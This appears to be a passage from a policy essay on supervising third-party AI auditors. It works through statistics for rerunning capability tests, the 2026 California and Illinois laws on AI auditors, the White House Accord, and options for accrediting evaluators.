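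KPMG used the stolen information to alter past audit work before inspectors saw it. The firm paid a $50 million penalty for this and for cheating on internal training exams, according to the SEC's *KPMG Paying $50 Million Penalty for Illicit Use of PCAOB Data* (2019). PCAOB (2022) fined KPMG's former head of audit $100,000 for failing to supervise the staff involved.

A court sentenced Holder to eight months in prison but later threw out the convictions of Holder and three people who had pleaded guilty. The government also dropped its cases against a former KPMG partner and another former inspection leader. It conceded that it hadn't proved the inspection plans were "property", which the fraud charges required, according to King & Spalding's *Auditor Liability Bulletin*. The reversals were based on that legal point, not on whether the leak had happened.

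### What rerunning an AI test could detect

An inspector who opened Marlow's files might find an accurate record of a weak test. A supervisor who reran the test could find out how weak it was. Suppose Marlow reports that a model passes 40% of 200 cyber tasks, and a supervisor with stronger elicitation gets 52% on 200 fresh tasks of the same kind. If the tasks are independent, the standard error of the difference is

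√(0.4 × 0.6/200 + 0.52 × 0.48/200) ≈ 0.049,

or 4.9 percentage points. The 12-point gap is about 2.4 standard errors, and two equally good teams would differ by that much only about 1.5% of the time.

But Marlow's tasks come in related families, which made the variance 3.7 times as large in the earlier calculation. The same increase here raises the standard error of the difference to 9.5 points, so the gap is only about 1.3 standard errors. Chance would produce a gap that large about 21% of the time, so the supervisor couldn't fairly conclude that Marlow had missed anything.

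The supervisor would learn more about elicitation by repeating the same 200 tasks, because then neither team could have drawn an easier set. Suppose the supervisor's runs pass 30 tasks that Marlow's failed, and fail 6 that Marlow's passed. The net gain is again 24 tasks, or 12 points. If the teams were equally good, the net gain would be close to zero, with a standard error of √(30 + 6) = 6 tasks. The table gives the gap in standard errors, multiplying the variance by the same 3.7 for related tasks.

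| Rerun | Independent tasks | Related tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 200 fresh tasks | 2.4 | 1.3 |
| The same 200 tasks | 4.0 | 2.1 |

Fresh tasks can still help find other faults. If the answers to Marlow's tasks have leaked into the model's training data, the model should do worse on fresh tasks. If Marlow left out families of tasks at the client's request, a fresh set covering every family could show what the narrower test missed.

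The supervisor can't tell from a gap alone why it arose, since its own team may simply be more skilled. Comparing gaps across clients would help. Suppose the supervisor's reruns add 12 points to the score of the largest client's model, but an average of three points to the scores of Marlow's other three clients' models. If each client's gap has a standard error of three points, the nine-point difference is about 2.6 standard errors, a good reason to ask whether Marlow is more lenient with its largest client. If the tasks are related, the difference would be only about 1.4 standard errors, so the supervisor might need several years of reruns to be confident.

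### What else a rerun needs

The supervisor must test the same version of the model that the auditor tested, with the same safety filters on or off. Gujarat's colleges had to visit soon after the auditor because a factory's pollution varies. A model's files stay the same unless someone changes them, so the supervisor can rerun the tests months later if the developer has to preserve the tested version and let the supervisor check its digital fingerprint.

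Access has to be equal too. If Marlow had five days with the model and the supervisor has a month, part of the gap between their results will come from the extra time. The supervisor could first test the model under Marlow's conditions, then repeat the test with more time and fuller access. The first gap would reflect Marlow's work, and any increase in the second test would show how much the developer's restrictions had kept Marlow from finding.

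Stored transcripts would help the supervisor tell whether a gap came from better prompts, a broken tool or a grading mistake, and whether the additional passes were real. Marlow should hand over its transcripts when it issues each report, before anyone chooses which tests to repeat. The developer will learn of a rerun when it must provide the model, and could warn Marlow, but by then Marlow couldn't alter the record as KPMG did.

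Reruns also cost money. In Gujarat, Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimated costs of about $1,300 per plant and benefits of $7,300. Marlow earns $6 million a year from 12 reports, or $500,000 each. If the supervisor reran a random fifth of Marlow's tests, each at half the cost of the original, the reruns would cost an average of $600,000 a year, a tenth of Marlow's fees.

For that price, a report that Marlow shaded through weak elicitation would have a 20% chance of a rerun. If reruns exposed the shading half the time and Marlow shaded one report a year, a supervisor would have a 27% chance of catching Marlow within three years, nearly twice the 14% chance for assessors who only read the files. A levy on developers could pay for the reruns, provided the developers had no say in which tests the supervisor repeated.

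## Laws and proposals for approving AI auditors

California enacted two laws on AI auditors on 9 September 2026. SB 813 has the state designate auditors that have shown expertise in assessing AI risks, and AB 1405 creates a public registry of AI auditors and sets rules for their conduct. Neither law requires anyone to repeat an auditor's tests. Illinois goes further by requiring the largest developers to hire an outside auditor every year, but it leaves them to find a competent one.

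### SB 813: a designation nobody has to use

SB 813 calls a designated auditor an independent verification organization (IVO). Before the final vote, the legislature dropped a proposed state commission that would have written AI safety standards. Some summaries still mention the commission, including the one above the enacted text in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026).

The enacted law gives the work to California's Government Operations Agency. By 1 January 2028 the agency must decide what applicants have to submit, how it will judge them and how it will suspend or remove them. The law sets no date for designating the first IVO. Applicants must describe their qualifications and the benchmarks and methods they propose to use, and the agency must consider at least whether an applicant:

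- can assess the risks of an AI system and identify suitable metrics and methods
- has staff or contractors with enough technical expertise
- identifies and manages its conflicts of interest
- is independent of the company it assesses

An IVO may charge the company it audits market rates if the payment doesn't depend on the result. An earlier draft of the bill was stricter. It defined an IVO as an auditor without "any financial, operational, or management dependence" on the company, according to the bill's history in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026). Marlow, the invented evaluator that earns 60% of its fees from one developer, would have failed that test for its largest client. The enacted law rules out operational and management dependence but not financial dependence. An IVO must only ensure that its financial relationships don't affect its judgment, so Marlow could probably qualify by documenting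 its safeguards, much as it could under ISO/IEC 17025.

A strict reader could have taken the draft to exclude every evaluator that charges a fee, which was a reason to change it. Defining financial dependence would have solved that problem and kept the ban. The agency can still add a definition, because the four criteria are a minimum. It could adopt a limit like the SEC's 10%, or require an IVO to be able to stay in business for a year without any one client.

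In writing its procedures for suspension and termination, the agency must consider six matters:

- failure to follow appropriate standards
- material misrepresentations in applications, audit reports or required disclosures
- conflicts of interest that impair independence
- inadequate documentation
- conduct that casts reasonable doubt on the IVO's integrity, objectivity or competence
- lapses in cybersecurity

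The last of these suits AI evaluation because an evaluator may hold hacking tasks or have access to unreleased models. Weak elicitation might count as a failure to follow appropriate standards, but only once such standards exist.

It is less clear how the agency would learn of a problem. The law doesn't require it to visit IVOs, read their files or reassess them, and designations don't expire. The only regular check is a yearly report that each IVO writes about itself. The report summarizes the IVO's standards and methods and lists any changes to its application, its governance policies or its funding that bear on its independence. The first report is due no sooner than 12 months after designation. If the agency designated Marlow in January 2028 and its largest client's share of its fees rose to 80% in March, Marlow wouldn't have to report this before January 2029.

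IVOs may also redact these reports to protect trade secrets, among other reasons, and the law doesn't guarantee the agency an unredacted copy. Marlow might argue that its income from each client is a trade secret. It would have to describe and justify the redaction in any published version and keep the full text for five years.

Developers have little legal reason to hire an IVO. The law states that they don't have to hire one to develop or release a model. If someone sues over harm caused by a model, an audit that followed a standard identified under the law is relevant evidence but doesn't settle the case. Early drafts offered developers much more legal protection. At first, certification by a state-designated body would have been a defense to liability. Under a later draft, courts would instead have presumed that a certified developer had taken reasonable care. Those drafts would have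 created a large market for certifiers, but they would also have given developers a strong reason to look for the most lenient one.

### AB 1405: a registry with rules of conduct

AB 1405 gives the same agency until 1 January 2029 to open its registry. From that date nobody may offer, sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering. The final text, in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires auditors to submit a description of their services, a list of the California laws they audit against, any accreditations they hold and an operating procedure that names the standards they apply. They must report any material change within 90 days.

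The agency can register an auditor without checking its competence, so registration isn't accreditation. The registry must carry a notice that the state doesn't endorse the auditors on it. Customers might overlook the notice and treat registration as approval, because every registered auditor must display its state registration number in its advertising. American insurance regulators made a similar mistake when they relied on any rating agency registered with the SEC.

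The conduct rules are more substantial. Registered auditors may not audit their own work or take on an audit if a financial, business or employment tie would reasonably be expected to impair their independence. Reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count as such a tie by itself, but the wording leaves open whether dependence on one client's fees does. The agency may adopt further professional standards and could settle the question there.

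The legislature weakened the rules on auditors taking jobs with the companies they audit. An earlier draft barred them from accepting a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it, and expressly overrode California's law against noncompete agreements to do so. The enacted law bars people from seeking, discussing or accepting a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit. A tester could therefore legally apply to the developer as soon as their work on the audit ends, though the hope of a job might have influenced that work.

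The 12-month limit on people moving from a developer to an auditor survived in a narrower form. The draft would have barred an audit if the company had employed the auditor at any time in the previous year. The final law bars a firm from assigning a person who, in that year, had material responsibility for the subject of the audit or took a material part in it. This is more sensible for a large firm, because one new recruit no longer disqualifies everyone, but it also lets a developer's former sales manager join the audit immediately. Marlow's two-year bars are stricter in both respects.

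Under AB 1405, an audit report must describe its scope, results and limits, including any material gaps in the auditor's access. The report goes to the audited company, and AB 1405 doesn't require anyone to publish it. Where appropriate, the auditor must also describe measures that would fix each deficiency. Certifiers of AI management systems, by contrast, may not suggest solutions, because that is close to consultancy. An AI auditor in California might recommend a new safety filter one year and judge it the next. The ban on auditing one's own work covers anything the auditor "materially designed", but it is unclear whether that includes something the auditor only recommended.

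Enforcement depends on complaints. Anyone can report misconduct through the agency's website, and the agency may then investigate. An auditor that commits a violation can be removed from the registry and referred to the Attorney General, after it has had a chance to correct the problem or contest the removal. The law also forbids auditors from silencing or punishing employees who report violations. This protection matters because few others would have reason to complain about a lenient audit, since the client benefits from the leniency and the public may never see the audit.

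Licensed accountants must register, but they count as meeting the law's requirements on reports, independence and competence if they follow their own professional standards. If the agency finds that an accountant in good standing broke the law, it notifies the California Board of Accountancy, which investigates and reports back. This avoids some duplication, because accountancy already has an established disciplinary system and AI auditing does not. But the board would have no obvious way to tell whether an accountant had relied on a weak capability test.

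The registry could be expensive. California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2025) reports that the agency expected an earlier version to cost $5 million to $10 million a year. OSHA expected to spend $870,000 in 2012 on its whole laboratory program, which included assessing the laboratories. If 40 auditors registered and their fees covered the California estimate, each would pay $125,000 to $250,000 a year, or about 2% to 4% of Marlow's revenue. Accounting firms could easily afford that fee, but it might keep a small nonprofit from registering.

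### Whether a covered AI audit includes testing a model

Both laws define a covered AI audit as one that assesses the "internal controls, processes, or systems" that a company has put in place for an AI model and needs in order to comply with state law. A capability evaluation measures the model itself, so it isn't a covered audit on the plainest reading.

The history of SB 813 supports this reading. An earlier draft defined a covered audit as one that assesses whether a model "meets minimum safety, efficacy, reliability, or security requirements" under state law. That definition would have included at least some tests of models. The legislature replaced it with the wording about internal controls.

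However, California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act requires large developers to publish a safety framework and comply with it. If a developer promises in its framework to use a filter that blocks requests about weapons, the filter is arguably a system the developer needs to comply, and an auditor might have to test the model to see whether the filter works. The table applies the definition to four jobs Marlow might take on.

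| Marlow's work | Covered AI audit? |
|---|---|
| Counting how many of 200 cyber tasks a model passes | Probably not, because this measures the model's ability |
| Sending dangerous requests to see whether a promised filter stops them | Arguably, if the developer's framework promises the filter |
| Checking from records whether the developer ran the tests in its framework | Yes |
| Checking whether the developer follows a voluntary AI standard | Only for controls that state law also requires |

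So in 2029 Marlow could probably sell its cyber tests in California without registering, and AB 1405's conflict rules wouldn't apply to those tests. A customer who saw Marlow's registration number might assume the rules did apply. The agency can adopt regulations to clarify borderline cases, but it can't change the definition.

SB 813 leaves it unclear whether evaluators who only test AI systems can register as IVOs. It defines IVOs by their expertise in assessing the risks "posed by an AI system or model", which sounds much more like Marlow's work. But it also defines an IVO as a kind of AI auditor, and an AI auditor as someone who conducts covered audits. Under another clause, an IVO doesn't have to audit compliance with state law to register. The legislature probably meant to let evaluators who only test apply, and the agency should say so in its criteria. Otherwise the evaluators with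 the most relevant skills may not know whether they are eligible.

### Illinois makes audits compulsory

Illinois became the first state to require yearly third-party audits of frontier developers when its governor signed SB 315 in July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, 2026). From 1 January 2028, the requirement applies to developers that have trained a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations and that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year.

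The engrossed version of the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* requires a qualified auditor to have "demonstrated competence", including experience employing or contracting with people who have technical expertise in frontier model safety. The auditor and the company it audits may not have a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The auditor must also follow generally accepted auditing standards and best practices.

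The audit provisions don't specify to whom the auditor must demonstrate its competence. No agency approves auditors in advance, so the developer is the first to judge whether its auditor is competent. The phrase "financial interest" clearly excludes an auditor that owns shares in the developer. It is less clear whether it excludes Marlow, which owns no shares but would have to close if its largest client left.

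Illinois auditors have a legal right to all the material they reasonably need, including unredacted versions of what the developer has published. Many evaluators lack this right. The developer may make auditors read the material on its premises and may restrict note-taking and copying. These limits protect secrets, but they could also prevent anyone from checking the audit later, because a supervisor can't tell whether the conclusion followed from the evidence if the auditor left with almost no notes. The developer should at least have to preserve what the auditor saw.

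In Illinois, the auditor's report must cover its methods, its conflicts of interest and any material deviation from the law. Within 30 days, the developer must publish a summary and a redacted copy of the report, and send the redacted copy to the state's emergency-management agency and Attorney General. Outsiders will therefore learn more about an Illinois audit than about a covered audit in California. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) reports penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, which only the Attorney General can seek.

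The audit checks whether the developer complied with the law and its own framework. The framework must describe how the developer uses third parties to assess catastrophic risks, but the auditor doesn't have to repeat the third parties' tests. A developer that promised an easy biological test and then ran it could pass the audit, and could also earn a certificate for its management system.

### A study in Virginia and a licensing plan in Congress

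Virginia is taking a slower approach. HB 797, the Virginia General Assembly's *An Act to direct the Joint Commission on Technology and Science* (2026), orders a study of whether the state should create a framework for independent verification organizations (IVOs). The commission must consider whether measurable indicators of AI risk exist, what other states do and what a framework would cost. If it favors a framework, it must also examine whether the state could license IVOs and which agency could run the scheme. Its report was due by 1 November 2026. A budget amendment, the Virginia General Assembly's *Evaluate Framework for Independent Verification Organizations* (2026), provided $25,000, which is very little for a study this broad.

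A draft bill in Congress would create the strongest approval system of these American plans. California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) describes the Great American AI Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released for discussion in June. Under the draft, a federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation would license IVOs, set their qualifications and conflict-of-interest rules, and suspend or revoke their licenses. Large frontier developers would have to hire a licensed IVO twice a year and give it timely access to staff and unredacted records. The center would receive the audit results and could refer problems to the Attorney General.

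This would combine compulsory audits with approval of auditors. Illinois requires audits but does not approve auditors, while California has a designation for auditors but does not require developers to use designated ones. The draft would let the center decide how closely to monitor the IVOs, and the committee's description mentions no requirement that the center repeat their assessments.

### The White House Accord

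The six companies that signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026 will need auditors before any of these laws takes effect. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean AI in general, as Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) point out in *AISN #83*. Its four layers are safety controls, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight. Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026) reports that the accord is voluntary, though "morally binding", and leaves room for later federal legislation.

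The accord originally had no dates. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists the deadlines that the companies accepted in December. By 31 December 2026, each must form an internal safety team, hire an external auditor and announce a plan for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, each must have minimum internal standards for those controls and should aim to hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

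The deadline for hiring auditors falls a month before the deadline for the standards they will apply, which the companies will write themselves. A company could easily pick a firm whose skills don't fit the controls it later adopts. Stan also notes that no deadline requires the auditors to finish their work. A company could therefore meet every deadline by signing a contract, without completing an audit.

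The accord doesn't define a qualified auditor, but the companies could borrow a definition from Illinois, whose audit requirement will probably apply to most of them from 2028. They could publish each auditor's name, evidence of its competence and its financial ties to the company. Outsiders could then question the choice of auditor, although this information wouldn't show that the auditor was good.

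### Who supports auditor rules, and why

Supporters of the California bills mostly argued that someone has to establish who is qualified to evaluate AI. The Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, told the Assembly committee that there were no reliable standards for who may test advanced AI. It preferred relying on an expert body to writing technical requirements into statute, because those requirements might be obsolete before they took effect. Omidyar Network (2026), a philanthropic and investment organization, supported both bills as a durable framework for AI safety and accountability.

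These endorsements predate the final amendments. The Alliance specifically praised the commission and its power to update standards, but the enacted SB 813 has neither. The Government Operations Agency must look at existing standards and set criteria for IVOs, but it doesn't have to write any standard for testing a model.

OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the Illinois bill. They already admit outside assessors, so a legal duty to do so would probably burden them less than it would burden a competitor that doesn't. In June, Anthropic asked for more than Illinois requires, proposing that evaluators should be able to examine a developer's most capable models and publish their disagreements with its risk report. It also wanted the government to write standards for evaluators, explore licensing them and arrange pooled funding, so that no evaluator would depend on one developer. Pooled funding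 would protect Marlow's independence more than anything in the state laws.

Industry associations opposed the California bills. The Business Software Alliance (2025) opposed an earlier version of AB 1405. The California Chamber of Commerce, the technology association TechNet and two other groups also opposed that version, writing in a joint letter that AI auditing was "virtually non-existent" as a profession. They argued that auditors first needed professional standards, certified expertise, a duty of confidentiality and consequences for misconduct.

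That is a good reason not to rely on audits by unqualified firms, but it does little to weaken the case for rules for auditors, because such rules are how a profession gets those things. The Assembly committee drew much the same conclusion from the letter, reasoning that the main obstacle to compulsory audits was the lack of a framework for deciding who may conduct them.

The Chamber made a stronger objection to the proposed commission, arguing that seven people couldn't have the expertise to judge standards for medicine, finance, transport and every other use of AI, and that the bill didn't make clear whether the standards would be advisory or binding. Dropping the commission met this objection but also removed the body that would have written the standards the Chamber had said were missing.

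TechNet warned of a patchwork of state rules, since Ohio and Connecticut were pursuing their own plans. Most of the rules enacted so far are compatible. An auditor with no financial interest in the developer and no pay tied to results would meet both California's and Illinois's rules on those points. Keeping records could be harder, because California requires auditors to keep the basis for their results for ten years, while Illinois lets developers forbid them to copy or retain material. An auditor that wanted to use one audit for both states would need the developer to store the evidence on its behalf.

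Executives of audit firms who call for auditor standards have a commercial interest too. Desai, for example, wants minimum qualifications, disclosure of conflicts of interest and independent quality reviews. These requests are reasonable, and Desai also warns against making audits too expensive for small developers. But established firms can meet formal qualifications more easily than a new group of skilled testers can, so a regulator should ask for evidence of skill, such as results from testing a model that experts already know well, and not only years of audit experience.

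### Assurance levels and the British roadmap

*Frontier AI Auditing*, the January 2026 proposal by Brundage and colleagues, defines four AI Assurance Levels based on what an audit could have discovered. The lowest is an audit with limited time and access, and the highest is continuous verification designed to work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. The proposal recommends the lowest level as a starting point for frontier developers generally, and the second-lowest as a near-term goal for the most advanced.

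Unlike a list of approved auditors, the levels would show readers how much an audit could have uncovered. Marlow might be excellent and still learn little in five days with an account set up by the client. If its report carried the lowest level, readers would know not to treat it as protection against a fraud like PIP's. An accreditation body could also use the levels to approve Marlow for short audits but not continuous ones. However, companies may advertise the label without explaining it, as some do with ISO certificates.

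In its *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap*, published in September 2025, the British government considered whether to certify individual auditors, certify their methods or accredit their firms. It thought it was too early to accredit firms while standards for AI assurance were immature. It preferred to build a profession first, starting with a voluntary code of ethics and a description of the skills auditors need, and possibly certifying or registering individuals later. It also announced an £11 million fund for new assurance methods.

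This caution is justified for capability testing, where there is little agreed practice for an accreditation body to assess evaluators against. It is less convincing for work that changes more slowly, such as record-keeping and software control. UKAS has since accredited certifiers of AI management systems, for which a standard existed. Certifying individuals also does not address financial pressure on their employer.

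### Who could accredit the auditors

Someone has to make these judgments, and each candidate lacks something important.

| Candidate | Expertise | Secure access to models | Funding | Power to sanction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| National accreditation body, such as UKAS | Strong on procedures; would need to hire capability testers | None of its own; sees the evaluator's files and watches tests | Fees from the evaluators it assesses | Can suspend or withdraw accreditation |
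| NIST | Writes guides to AI testing and already accredits laboratories | Depends on developers' cooperation | Mainly the federal budget | Limited to accreditation unless Congress adds more |
| State agency, such as California's | Would need to hire or borrow most of it | Neither California law guarantees any | Fees from auditors and the state budget | Can end a designation or registration and refer cases for enforcement |
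| Government AI institute, such as the AI Security Institute | Strongest, because it builds and runs such tests | Already tests unreleased models, by agreement | Public money | None over evaluators |
| New oversight board | Could recruit for the purpose | Whatever the law grants | Could come from a levy on developers | Could include fines and bans |

The AI Security Institute understands the tests best, but it would have a conflict of interest as an accreditor, because it evaluates the same models as the firms it would accredit and helps to fund METR. If the institute and an applicant disagreed about a model, the institute would be judging a critic of its own work. EU law guards against this kind of conflict by forbidding accreditation bodies to compete with the assessors they accredit. The federal draft has the same weakness, since its center would both evaluate AI systems and license independent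 verification organizations.

A national accreditation body avoids that conflict and could start soonest, but on its own it would probably repeat UKAS's mistake of checking procedures more closely than judgments. A new board could have every power it needed, but it would take years to set up, and politicians could quickly weaken it, as the board that inspects US auditors shows. NIST has useful experience with laboratories, but developers and evaluators may cooperate with it less freely once it can punish them.

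It would make sense to divide the work. An accreditation body could check procedures, a government institute could supply experts and repeat some tests, and a regulator with legal powers could decide on financial ties and sanctions. The institute's experts should not work on applications from groups it funds.

California could do much of this under SB 813. The agency could treat accreditation as evidence of sound procedures, because the law directs it to draw on existing standards. It could also add its own limit on how much of an IVO's income comes from one client. Repeating tests would be harder, since neither California law lets the agency demand a model from a developer. But the agency could probably require, as a condition of designation, that an IVO's contracts let experts chosen by the state rerun its tests. Developers could refuse these contracts and hire someone else, as long as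 the law doesn't require them to use an IVO.
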